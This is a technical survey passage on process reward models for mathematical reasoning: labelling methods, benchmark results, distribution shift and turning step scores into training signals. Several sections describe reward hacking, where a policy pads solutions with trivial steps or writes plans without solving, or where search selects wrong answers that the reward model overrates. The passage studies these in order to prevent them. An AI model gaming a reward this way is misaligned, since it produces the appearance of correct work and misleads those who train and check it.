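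Some PRMs seem to have turned into outcome reward models. For four of those that Zhang and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score in a selected solution fell on the final step more than 40% of the time. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were largely judging answers. Best-of-N performance depends little on finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model trained to score whole solutions, reached 68.9% on best-of-8, close to the 69.3% reached by a PRM of the same size. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors, it scored 38.9 and the PRM scored 78.3.

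### Which differences come from the labels

The two automatic sets contain the same problems and solutions, so the gap between 40.1 and 46.5 is a fair measure of the difference between rollout and judge labels. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, a different model wrote its solutions, and its developers deliberately searched for convincing wrong answers. Some of its advantage could come from better-chosen solutions, so the gap between 46.5 and 56.5 does not isolate what human annotators add.

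Differences between datasets can change a PRM's score substantially, even when the basic labelling method is the same. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PRM on 440,000 samples from Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from rollouts. It scored 28.9 on ProcessBench, 11.2 points below the PRM trained on their own rollout labels. The two datasets differ in size, in the models that wrote the solutions and in the models that completed them. Together, these differences changed the score by more than the ten-point gap between judge labels and human labels. Isolating the value of human labels would require people and a judge to label the same large set of solutions.

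Luo and colleagues report the opposite ranking and conclude that OmegaPRM's automatic labels train a better PRM than human labels do. In their weighted vote on MATH-500 with Gemini Pro, the PRM trained on OmegaPRM's labels reached 69.4%, compared with 67.6% for the one trained on PRM800K's human labels.

The result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' experiment because it measures answer selection, not error detection. The comparison also gave OmegaPRM an advantage, since the Gemini model under test had written OmegaPRM's training solutions, while a different model had written PRM800K's. With Gemma 2 27B, which wrote neither set, OmegaPRM's lead over PRM800K shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, or from nine problems to five out of 500. Luo and colleagues call for a fuller comparison of human and automatic annotation.

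### Keeping only the labels that two methods share

Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so agreement between them is evidence that a label is right. Zhang and colleagues' *consensus filtering* keeps a solution only if both methods locate the first error at the same step, or both find none. It kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. The PRM trained on the kept samples did about as well on ProcessBench as the one trained on all the judge labels, and far better than the one trained on all the rollout labels.

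How much it helps to keep only the labels on which the two methods agree depends on whether they fail in the same way. Suppose a ten-step solution contains an error, and each method independently locates it half the time. If their wrong verdicts are spread evenly over the ten other possibilities (the nine other steps and "no error"), they agree on the right step 25% of the time and on the same wrong verdict 2.5% of the time, so 91% of the kept labels are right. If both methods always report "no error" when they fail, they agree on a wrong verdict 25% of the time, and only half of the kept labels are right. The second case is a real risk because a judge often misses subtle errors and rollouts can reach the right answer despite them.

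Zhang and colleagues then built a larger training set with the same kind of filter and released two PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the same base model trained on PRM800K. On best-of-8, it picked correct solutions 67.6% of the time, finally beating the majority vote. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) puts the model's training set at 1.8 million examples, about seven times as many as PRM800K supplied. In solutions that reached the right answer through wrong steps, the model located 53.9% of the errors. A large set of filtered automatic labels can therefore train a model to find errors better than the best-known human dataset can, even though a single human label is probably more reliable.

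### Preferences

Preferences have no right answer to check against, so the usual test is to train one model on human choices (RLHF) and another on a judge model's choices (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), then ask people which model's outputs they prefer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran this test on summaries in *RLAIF* (2023). People preferred each model's summaries to those of a supervised baseline about 70% of the time, and in direct comparisons they preferred the two models equally often.

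This result and the one from *Constitutional AI* suggest that AI preferences can replace human ones for such tasks. The results don't carry over to step labels, because readers can like a solution without noticing an error in it.

### ProcessBench scores and harder tests

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by 12 models. The table lists scores for PRMs and for general models that act as judges.

| Model | Year | Training labels for steps | ProcessBench |
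|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 2024 | Rollouts | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 2024 | None specific to the task | 61.9 |
| o1-mini as judge | 2024 | None specific to the task | 87.9 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 2025 | Human | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 2025 | Rollouts and judge, filtered | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 2025 | Rollouts and judge, filtered | 78.3 |
| GPRM, 14B | 2026 | Teacher model, then PRM800K | 75.8 |

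*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the newest result. Its PRM judges each step using the rest of the solution and its own earlier verdicts. The later steps help it judge reasoning that takes a detour and then corrects itself. The model was trained first on a teacher model's analyses and then, by reinforcement learning, on difficult examples from PRM800K. It scores highest among the PRMs in the paper's comparison, which omits the 72-billion-parameter model's score of 78.3. GPRM is about a fifth of that model's size, so the result is progress in efficiency more than in accuracy. o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, still scores 12 points higher than GPRM.

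A verifier's ProcessBench score is a poor guide to how well it can check the work of strong models. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad and Putnam problems. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a verifier can't rely on a remembered answer. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps. At locating the first error, the 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

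Later verifiers catch more of these errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two methods that use GPT-5.4 mini, and both found about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. This figure is not comparable with GPT-5's 69.7 because it doesn't account for sound steps wrongly flagged as errors.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge 888 university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, scoring each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 76.0, when only the verdict counted. When the model's reasons also had to agree with the experts' analysis, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest, with 65.1. Most models were too lenient, especially Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's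 verdicts had varied, so these scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs.

A few thousand expert labels are evidently still useful for training a verifier. In the same study, Kong and colleagues started with a 35-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0 on the 888 proofs and trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. The resulting system accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks. It scored 82.1 on a different held-out set, well above GPT-5.5, though the eight checks account for some of the gain.

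### The price of a label and the choice of reference

Labeling *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours of human work, or about 16 minutes per step. The PRM800K instructions allowed about 30 seconds per step. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, each solution in *Hard2Verify* cost about $125 to label.

Language models can grade proofs cheaply. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had five models grade 200 olympiad proofs against reference solutions. The price per proof ranged from $0.0016 for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, excluding the work of writing the reference solutions. The models matched the human pass-or-fail decision on 80% to 88% of proofs, but failing every proof would have matched on 72%. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel counted a proof as passing only if three cheap judges all passed it. Human graders had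 still failed about one in seven of the proofs that met this standard.

Expert human labels therefore remain the better reference for checking other labels, but they are not always better training data, as the 73.5 from filtered labels shows. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) is more favourable to human annotation and argues that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench, where its PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low. But the strongest PRM in that comparison is again the Qwen model, whose step labels came from rollouts and a judge.

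Whether human labels are a good reference also depends on who supplies them. An annotator with 30 seconds per step could check grade-school arithmetic but would miss many of the gaps in a doctoral-level proof. When a strong judge and a single annotator disagree about such a proof, the annotator may be wrong, so another person should settle it.

### A procedure for validating labels

A developer can check automatic labels against human labels on a modest sample before training on millions. The numbers below apply when agreement is near 90% and solutions have about ten steps.

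1. Define an error before anyone starts. Kong and colleagues' experts distinguish a *fatal* error, which invalidates the proof, from a *recoverable* one, such as a slip in notation. The first slip in a proof is often not the error that makes it fail. The instructions should also say whether a correct step that leads nowhere counts as wrong, and how to treat steps that depend on an earlier mistake.

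2. Stratify the sample by difficulty. The policy's solve rate is a convenient measure. Within each level of difficulty, include solutions with right and wrong answers, and make sure to sample right answers whose steps all carry the label "correct", because false positives collect there. Weight the results by each group's share of the training data. If labels are 95% accurate on easy problems, 85% on medium ones and 60% on hard ones, and these make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, overall accuracy is 88.5%. That average would hide the failure on hard problems.

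3. Label about 140 solutions. A margin of three points takes about 384 independent steps, but with a correlation of 0.3 between steps in the same solution, it takes about 1,420. Three equal groups would each have a margin of about five points. Choosing between two good judges takes a larger sample. In Grayzel's study, GPT-OSS-120B led DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 200 proofs and trailed it on 1,000.

4. Have two people label every solution independently, without seeing the automatic labels or each other's. A third person settles disagreements. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound, used this procedure where two language models had disagreed slightly, and discarded a solution if all three people disagreed. Discarding the hardest cases makes any labeller look better, so the developer should count them. Where the two models had agreed, a spot check found that two people also agreed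 on the position of errors more than 95% of the time. That figure would be too optimistic for the whole dataset.

5. Compare the automatic labeller with an individual annotator, not with perfection. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) provide a statistical procedure for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples, so a third person would have to label part of the sample. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and asks whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after an allowance ε for its lower cost.

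This test can be badly misleading when errors are rare. Suppose three annotators all mark the same five of 100 steps as wrong, and the model marks every step correct. The model does worse than each annotator on five steps and ties on the other 95. With ε = 0.1, it passes against all three despite finding no errors. Calderon and colleagues propose an adjustment for unbalanced labels. A simpler safeguard is to check the model's labels separately on the steps that people marked wrong.

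6. Report accuracy on correct and incorrect steps separately for each level of difficulty, along with kappa, the annotators' agreement before anyone settled their differences, and the number of discarded solutions. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole problems, as Grayzel does, because solutions to one problem tend to share errors. The report should also give the judge's exact version and prompt, the annotators' qualifications, and whether they saw a reference solution.

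7. Train a small reward model on the labels and test it both on finding errors and on its intended use. For best-of-N, include the majority vote as a baseline and have people read some of the selected solutions that have right answers. These solutions should come from the policy that the reward will actually score, since labels that are accurate for one policy's solutions may be less accurate for another's.

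## How a fixed sampling policy limits the reward signal

Developers often build a reward model from one policy's solutions, then use it to train a second policy or to select among the second policy's solutions. The second policy, called the *target policy*, may be a different model or the same model after further training. Either way, the reward model has to score text that differs from the text it learned from, a problem known as *distribution shift*.

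The shift can distort a reward in three ways. *Policy mismatch* means that labels from rollouts measure the rollout policy's chance of success, not the target policy's. *Limited coverage* means that the reward model has learned only from the kinds of steps its sampling policy produces. *Optimisation pressure* arises when the reward is used, because training and selection favour whatever the reward model scores too highly, which makes its mistakes more common.

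### The wrong policy's chance of success

Let *r* be a PRM's score for a prefix, *q*<sub>1</sub> the prefix's value under the rollout policy and *q*<sub>2</sub> its value under the target policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the PRM's error into two parts:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

Suppose the PRM predicts an 82% chance of success, a strong rollout policy succeeds 80% of the time, and a weaker target policy succeeds 30% of the time. The PRM's error for the target policy is 52 percentage points. Imperfect prediction accounts for 2 of those points, and the gap between the policies accounts for the other 50, which would remain even if the PRM learned its labels perfectly.

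If the PRM inflates the value of every prefix but preserves their order, the ranking is unaffected. But two policies can differ in which routes they are able to finish. Suppose the prefix above sets up a clever algebraic argument, and another prefix starts a plain check of cases. From the second prefix, the strong policy succeeds 60% of the time and the weak one 50%. A search that ranks prefixes by the strong policy's values will choose the algebra, which gives the weak policy a 30% chance of success instead of 50%.

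A finished solution has a value of 1 or 0 whichever policy wrote it, so the gap between the policies disappears at the end. Policy mismatch is therefore mainly a problem for search over unfinished solutions and for ranking rules that use earlier scores, such as the product or the minimum.

Progress rewards can avoid this problem in theory. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that a policy that maximises progress, measured under any rollout policy, also maximises the chance of a correct answer. For written solutions, this follows because the progress scores add up to *R* − *V*<sub>0</sub>, and the rollout policy affects only the constant *V*<sub>0</sub>. They also show that maximising values instead can produce a worse policy. The guarantee for progress still requires accurate scores on the steps that the target policy ends up writing, so the problem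 of coverage remains.

### Overestimation for weaker policies

Qiao and colleagues tested for policy mismatch with a PRM for problems with images, built on the 8-billion-parameter model InternVL3-8B. They took prefixes from held-out data, had a weaker 2-billion-parameter model complete each one 16 times, and compared its success rate with the PRM's score. The scores tended to be higher than the success rates. The PRM's errors were centred on zero when it was tested against labels from its original rollout policy, on held-out problems from another training source. The bias was larger on MathVision, a benchmark outside the training data, but the weaker model also wrote the prefixes there, so limited coverage could have contributed. They show the bias only as a histogram, without an average.

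*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the success rates of six target policies, measured by running rollouts from prefixes that each policy had written. Overestimation in the table is the average squared amount by which the score exceeded the success rate, counting underestimates as zero. The AIME problems are from 2024 and 2025.

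| Target policy | MATH-500, one attempt correct | MATH-500, overestimation | AIME, one attempt correct | AIME, overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.223 | 0.4% | 0.192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.177 | 2.7% | 0.223 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.114 | 7.8% | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.131 | 9.3% | 0.322 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.106 | 14.1% | 0.402 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 0.085 | 8.9% | 0.282 |

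Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker policies and harder problems. The MATH-500 results support the claim about weaker policies, but on AIME the stronger policies are generally overestimated more. All six policies usually fail on AIME, so the overestimation there is mostly the PRM's score itself, and the PRM evidently scores the stronger policies' steps higher. Those steps may well look more convincing, or even be correct, without leading to the right answer.

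Some of the apparent overestimation comes from what the PRM learned to measure rather than from a change of policy, because its filtered training labels are close to correctness labels.

Inflated scores do real damage when a program uses them to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a probability *C* of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

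rounded up. With *C* = 0.99, the score of 0.82 from the earlier example calls for three attempts. The weaker policy, with a true *p* of 0.30, needs 13, and three attempts would give it only a 66% chance. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the uncorrected scores cut the budget from 64 attempts to about one. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH-500 was then 22.8%, compared with 47.6% for the full best-of-64.

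Their correction uses rollouts on 500 training problems to retrain the PRM's output layer. The new layer predicts a range of likely success rates, and the program uses a low estimate from that range. With corrected scores, the same policy reached 46.2% using 64% of the attempts. On AIME the correction saved little compute, because the program still used over 90% of the full budget for every policy. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) replaces the fixed set of estimates with a more flexible curve.

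Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, works without rollouts by the target policy. It trains several scoring layers on the same model, learns how much weight to give each one for a given prefix, and then shifts weight towards the lower scores. If three layers start with equal weight and give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, their average is 0.70, and a moderate shift could lower it to about 0.48. Across four benchmarks with images, BayesianPRM raised average best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%.

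That test used InternVL3-8B as the target policy, not the weak model that revealed the bias. The method also has a weakness in the case it is meant for, because a weighted average can't fall below the lowest score in it, and all the layers learn from the same rollout labels. If every layer gives about 0.82 to a prefix whose actual value is 0.30, giving the lowest score more weight barely lowers the average.

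### Rare errors that become common

Limited coverage and optimisation pressure cause most of their damage in combination. If one type of error makes up 0.1% of the steps that the sampling policy generates, and the reward model misses it 60% of the time, the flaw affects 0.06% of steps. The flaw would be hard to find by checking labels, since a sample of 1,400 steps would contain only one or two errors of this type.

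Training against the reward model makes the missed errors more likely, because they receive as much reward as good steps. Once this type makes up 10% of the target policy's steps, the same flaw affects 6% of all its steps, making the reward model's mistakes 100 times as common even though the model itself has not changed.

The example illustrates a general bound. If *e*(*s*) is the reward model's error on a step *s*, taken together with its prefix, then

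$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e(s)] \;\le\; \max_s \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s)}{p_{\text{old}}(s)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e(s)]$$

The fraction is the *density ratio*, which measures how many times more likely the new policy is to produce the step than the old one. Here the largest ratio is 10% / 0.1% = 100, so the bound is 100 × 0.06% = 6%. This bound is exact because the reward model misjudges only steps that became more common. If it also misjudged 2% of all other steps, the true error under the new policy would be 7.8%, while the bound would be 206%, which is useless.

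Best-of-N selection can make a flaw at most N times as common as it is among the sampled solutions, because the chosen solution can contain the flaw only if at least one of the N solutions does. If 0.06% of sampled solutions contain an overrated error, it can appear in at most 0.96% of the solutions chosen by best-of-16, or 3.84% of those chosen by best-of-64.

Reinforcement learning has a much higher limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, use a standard result for training with a penalty for drifting from the initial policy π<sub>0</sub>. The best possible policy is

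$$\pi_*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\eta\, r(y)}$$

where η is larger when the penalty is weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1, this policy makes a solution at most *e*<sup>η</sup> times as likely as before. That is about 7 for η = 2 and 22,000 for η = 10.

If the old policy never writes a step that the new one does, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, but a finite training set can still miss rare steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected about 1.5 million step labels from each of two policies. An error that occurs once in ten million steps has an 86% chance of being absent from a set that size. The reward model will still score such a step, but only by generalising from other steps.

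### A reward model for a stronger policy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested PRMs on a target policy stronger than the one that supplied the training data. They used DeepSeek-math-7B-instruct to generate 15 solutions per problem and complete each prefix 16 times. They then trained PRMs based on Llama-3.1-8B on soft labels, hard labels and *entropy-regularised* labels, which lie between the two. The PRMs selected among solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a stronger model that solves 66.2% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt.

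| Solutions per problem | Entropy-regularised labels | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.1% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| 64 | 70.4% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

All three PRMs were useful for a policy that had written none of their training data, but none gave better results with more than 16 solutions to choose from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that a PRM built from a weaker policy gives a step a low score when the weaker policy fails from there, even if the stronger policy could finish the solution. They also report *reward hacking*, gaining a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A larger pool creates more chances of selecting a wrong solution that the PRM overrates.

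The experiment does not establish that the change of policy was the cause. When the DeepSeek model also wrote the test solutions, the gain on MATH-500 between 4 and 64 solutions was still small, and the same reward hacking appeared. The size of the reward model also mattered. With Mistral-MetaMath-7B as both the sampling policy and the target policy, a 1-billion-parameter PRM's accuracy fell from 37.0% with 16 solutions to 36.3% with 64, while a 3-billion-parameter PRM's rose from 38.9% to 41.9%. A weak reward model can evidently fail to pick out better solutions from a larger set even when the two policies are the same.

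The entropy-regularised labels have a theoretical attraction here. For a prefix with value *V* under the initial policy, the label is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\!\left(1 - V + V e^{\eta}\right)$$

Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that this reward is the right one for reaching the optimal policy π<sub>∗</sub>, even though it uses only the initial policy's rollouts. In principle, developers therefore wouldn't need rollouts from a policy they have not trained yet.

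The method removes the policy mismatch, but its labels depend heavily on whether the rollouts include rare successes. If the initial policy succeeds from a prefix 1% of the time and η is 10, the correct label is 0.54. But there is an 85% chance that 16 rollouts all fail, which would make the label 0.

### Outcome labels, step labels and coverage

Step labels carry more information than outcome labels, which might make a reward model more robust. Jia and colleagues ask whether a developer can recover step rewards from outcomes alone. The developer fits a reward for every step so that the rewards in each solution add up to its known outcome. But errors can cancel. If one step's reward is too high by 0.5 and another's is too low by 0.5, any solution that contains both has the right total. If a new policy produces one step without the other, the total will be wrong.

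They prove that such errors must be small if the old policy reaches the same state by many routes. Every route into a state can combine with every route out of it, so the errors before and after it can cancel in all the combinations only if they hardly vary. The resulting guarantee is

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the gap between the predicted and true average reward of a new policy π. *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of solutions with outcome labels, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward models, and 1 − δ is the probability that the guarantee holds. The candidates must include the true reward model. *C* is the largest density ratio for any single step from any state, and a *C* 100 times larger requires 100 times as many solutions for the same guarantee. Learning from step labels requires the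 same kind of coverage, so outcome labels are no worse than step labels, apart from factors that grow as a power of *H*.

The result is useful because *C* can be far smaller than the ratio for a whole trajectory. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of the ten choices in a trajectory, it is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times as likely to produce that trajectory. In a board game, many move orders lead to the same position, so the ratio for any one position could be much lower.

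For a language model, however, the state is usually the entire text so far, and only one route leads to it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their analysis of Direct Preference Optimization, that the step ratio then becomes essentially the trajectory ratio. Their theorem therefore loses most of its advantage for language models.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, brings back shared states by grouping texts with the same content, so that "Therefore x = 5" and a paraphrase of it count as one state. Grouping reveals a different limit. Each later step blurs the difference that an early step made, because good and bad early steps can lead to the same later states. If at most a fraction κ of the statistical difference survives each step, judging step *t* from final outcomes takes at least

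$$n \ge \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)^2}{\kappa^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

solutions, where Δ² measures the difference just after step *t* and ε is the error that the developer will tolerate. With κ = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes can be enough to judge a step about 110 steps before the end. With κ = 0.7, the limit is 32 steps. Further back than that, the developer needs labels on steps or checks partway through.

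Emadi's result is consistent with that of Jia and colleagues because his analysis covers processes in which the coverage ratio grows exponentially with length. His limit also applies when the old and new policies are identical, so outcome labels can be inadequate for long solutions even before the policy shifts. The values of κ above are examples. The result requires a grouping in which what comes next depends only on the current state.

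### Robustness to new problems

Some reward models generalize well to unfamiliar material. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs on exams released after they had compiled the training data. From 100 solutions per question, the PRM trained on human step labels picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. Its lead over voting was 11.6 points, compared with 8.6 on MATH. The exams included physics and chemistry, but the step labels came only from mathematics problems. The outcome model did worse than voting on all three Advanced Placement exams (calculus, chemistry and physics).

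This is good evidence that a reward model doesn't fail as soon as the problems change, but it doesn't show how the reward model would do with a new policy, because the same language model wrote the training and test solutions. Human correctness labels also avoid policy mismatch. Selecting from 100 solutions can make a flaw at most 100 times as common.

Luo and colleagues' results with OmegaPRM are more relevant. They trained their PRM on Gemini's solutions, but it also improved voting among answers from Gemma 2 27B, a policy that had not generated any of the training data.

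A reward model's design can also affect how well it handles new problems. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of *critic*, a model that predicts a policy's value during reinforcement learning. A scalar critic outputs a number directly, while a generative critic reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 10. Both learned to predict how often Qwen3-8B-Base would succeed on problems from DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset. The table shows their mean squared errors on DeepScaleR and three other sets of problems.

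| Problems | Shift from training | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic's advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. But the scalar critic's error did not rise steadily with the shift. It doubled on MATH-500 and was lower on AIME than on the training source, perhaps because a policy that nearly always fails is easy to predict. Shan and colleagues also used their own judgment to label the amount of shift.

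They suggest that the generative critic trained a better policy because it generalised better. That policy averaged 51.9% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the policy trained with the scalar critic. Both critics kept training alongside the policy, so the experiment does not show how either would do if it stayed fixed. A critic is also safer than a reward model if its predictions are used only as a baseline, because the policy then gains nothing from text that the critic overrates.

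### Judge labels and tree search

The table applies the three problems to the main ways of making a reward.

| Reward | Policy mismatch | Limited coverage | Optimisation pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on rollout labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PRM trained on human or judge correctness labels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge used directly to check steps | No | Gaps in the judge's own training | Yes |
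| PRM trained on values from tree search | Yes | Yes, but the search can add rare errors | Yes |
| Answer key | No | No | Only if the checker makes errors |

Judge labels avoid policy mismatch as long as the judge assesses correctness, because whether 36 − 20 is 16 does not depend on which model writes the next line. The mismatch returns if a developer asks the judge to estimate the policy's chance of success. Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to estimate how often Qwen3-8B-Base would succeed. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the policy's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's results and given the same information had an error of 0.051. GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than either model, but that skill is not enough to predict where a weaker model will go wrong.

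A PRM trained on judge labels has the same gaps in coverage as one trained on rollouts, because a sampling policy still writes the solutions. Using the judge directly removes this dependence, but training will still increase the frequency of errors the judge misses.

In tree search, policy mismatch can arise with only one model, because values such as AlphaMath's reflect how the policy performs with search. In the earlier example, the same model could succeed 80% of the time with search and 30% without it.

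Search improves coverage of rare errors, but it cannot add errors that the policy never samples. OmegaPRM, for example, looks for wrong answers that follow promising prefixes. If a search raised an error's share of the training steps from 0.1% to 1%, the density ratio for a policy that makes that error in 10% of its steps would fall from 100 to 10.

Search that uses a reward model to choose each step also applies much more pressure than best-of-N. Suppose a program generates eight candidates for each of ten steps and keeps the highest-scoring one each time. It generates 80 steps in total, the same number as best-of-8 with complete ten-step solutions. Best-of-8 can make a solution at most eight times as likely, while choosing at every step can make it up to 8<sup>10</sup>, or about a billion, times as likely. Real searches should stay far below that limit because no solution is likely to benefit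 fully at every step. Still, the added pressure helps explain why more searching with an unreliable reward model can reduce accuracy.

### More samples from the same policy

Collecting more data from the original policy helps with some of these problems. More labelled steps make the PRM better at predicting its training labels, and they add examples of errors that the policy makes only occasionally. A million steps contain about 1,000 examples of an error that occurs in 0.1% of steps. But collecting 100 examples of an error that occurs once in ten million steps would take about a billion steps, and the target policy may make that error often.

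With more outcomes, a developer can also judge earlier steps, but the range grows slowly. By Emadi's formula, doubling the number of outcomes extends it by about 6.6 steps when κ is 0.9 and about two when κ is 0.7.

Emadi argues that extra rollouts from each prefix are worth even less, because rollouts that share a prefix tend to succeed or fail together. If their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then *W* rollouts are worth only

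$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 500 rollouts are worth about five. This limit applies to learning about prefixes in general, for which it is better to sample more prefixes than to complete the same one again and again. It does not apply to the value of one particular prefix. Rollouts that a program samples separately from a fixed prefix are independent once the prefix is given, so every extra one makes that estimate more precise.

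The extra precision doesn't help if the rollouts come from the wrong policy. In the example with success rates of 80% and 30%, thousands more rollouts by the strong policy would only give a more precise estimate of its 80%. Sixteen rollouts by the target policy would estimate its 30% with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 80%.

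## Training on the reward and detecting exploitation

To train a policy on a PRM's step scores, the developer has to choose a rule for turning them into advantages. A poor rule can ruin the policy even when the PRM is fairly good at finding errors.

### Sums, minimums, mixtures and filters

The usual rule in reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with a minimum, in a method called PURE. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the PRM's score for step *i* of *n*, and step *w* has the lowest score, the two rules are

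$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

Under the second rule, steps after the worst one get neither credit nor blame. The table uses made-up scores to show what the first step receives in three attempts at the baker's problem.

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
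| Three correct lines | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | 2.80 | 0.90 |
| The same lines plus seven trivial ones, such as "36 is more than 20" | The same, plus seven of 0.98 | 9.66 | 0.90 |
| Ten trivial lines, then "So she needs 5 bags" | Ten of 0.98, then 0.05 | 9.85 | 0.05 |

Padding more than triples the sum, and the padded wrong answer has the highest sum. Comparing attempts within a group does not help, because the padded ones still score highest. The minimum doesn't change when the policy adds harmless lines, and a single bad step is enough to give the wrong attempt a low score.

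The sum fails differently when a PRM gives wrong steps negative scores, as some do. Cheng and colleagues show a nine-step attempt from their own training in which three lines of planning precede a flawed solution. Under the sum, the planning lines had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every later line had a negative advantage. Repeated often enough, such updates teach the policy to write plans without solving the problem. Under the minimum, all nine advantages were negative, and the first wrong step had the largest penalty.

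In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum, which multiplies each score by a weight that grows as the score falls:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i, \qquad T = 0.1$$

These add up to 0.93 for the short attempt in the table and 0.96 for the padded correct one, so a slight incentive to pad remains. The exact minimum instead favours solutions with few steps, because each extra step is another chance of a low score.

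Rahman and colleagues tried adding step scores to an outcome reward. Their combined reward was 0.6*y* + 0.4*k*/*n*, where *y* is 1 if their PRM accepts the whole solution and *k*/*n* is the fraction of steps it marks correct.

They also tried a filter that keeps an attempt's advantage only on steps whose label matches the advantage's sign. In the baker example, the filter removes the −0.58 penalty from the two correct lines of the attempt that gave 16 and keeps it on the last line. A failed attempt therefore gets no penalty if the PRM marks every step as correct.

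### PURE in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K's human labels. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, about the same as the earlier PRM trained on those labels. They then used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the PRM's step scores to compute the return, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Training stayed stable for more than 200 updates when they used the minimum step score instead.

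| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
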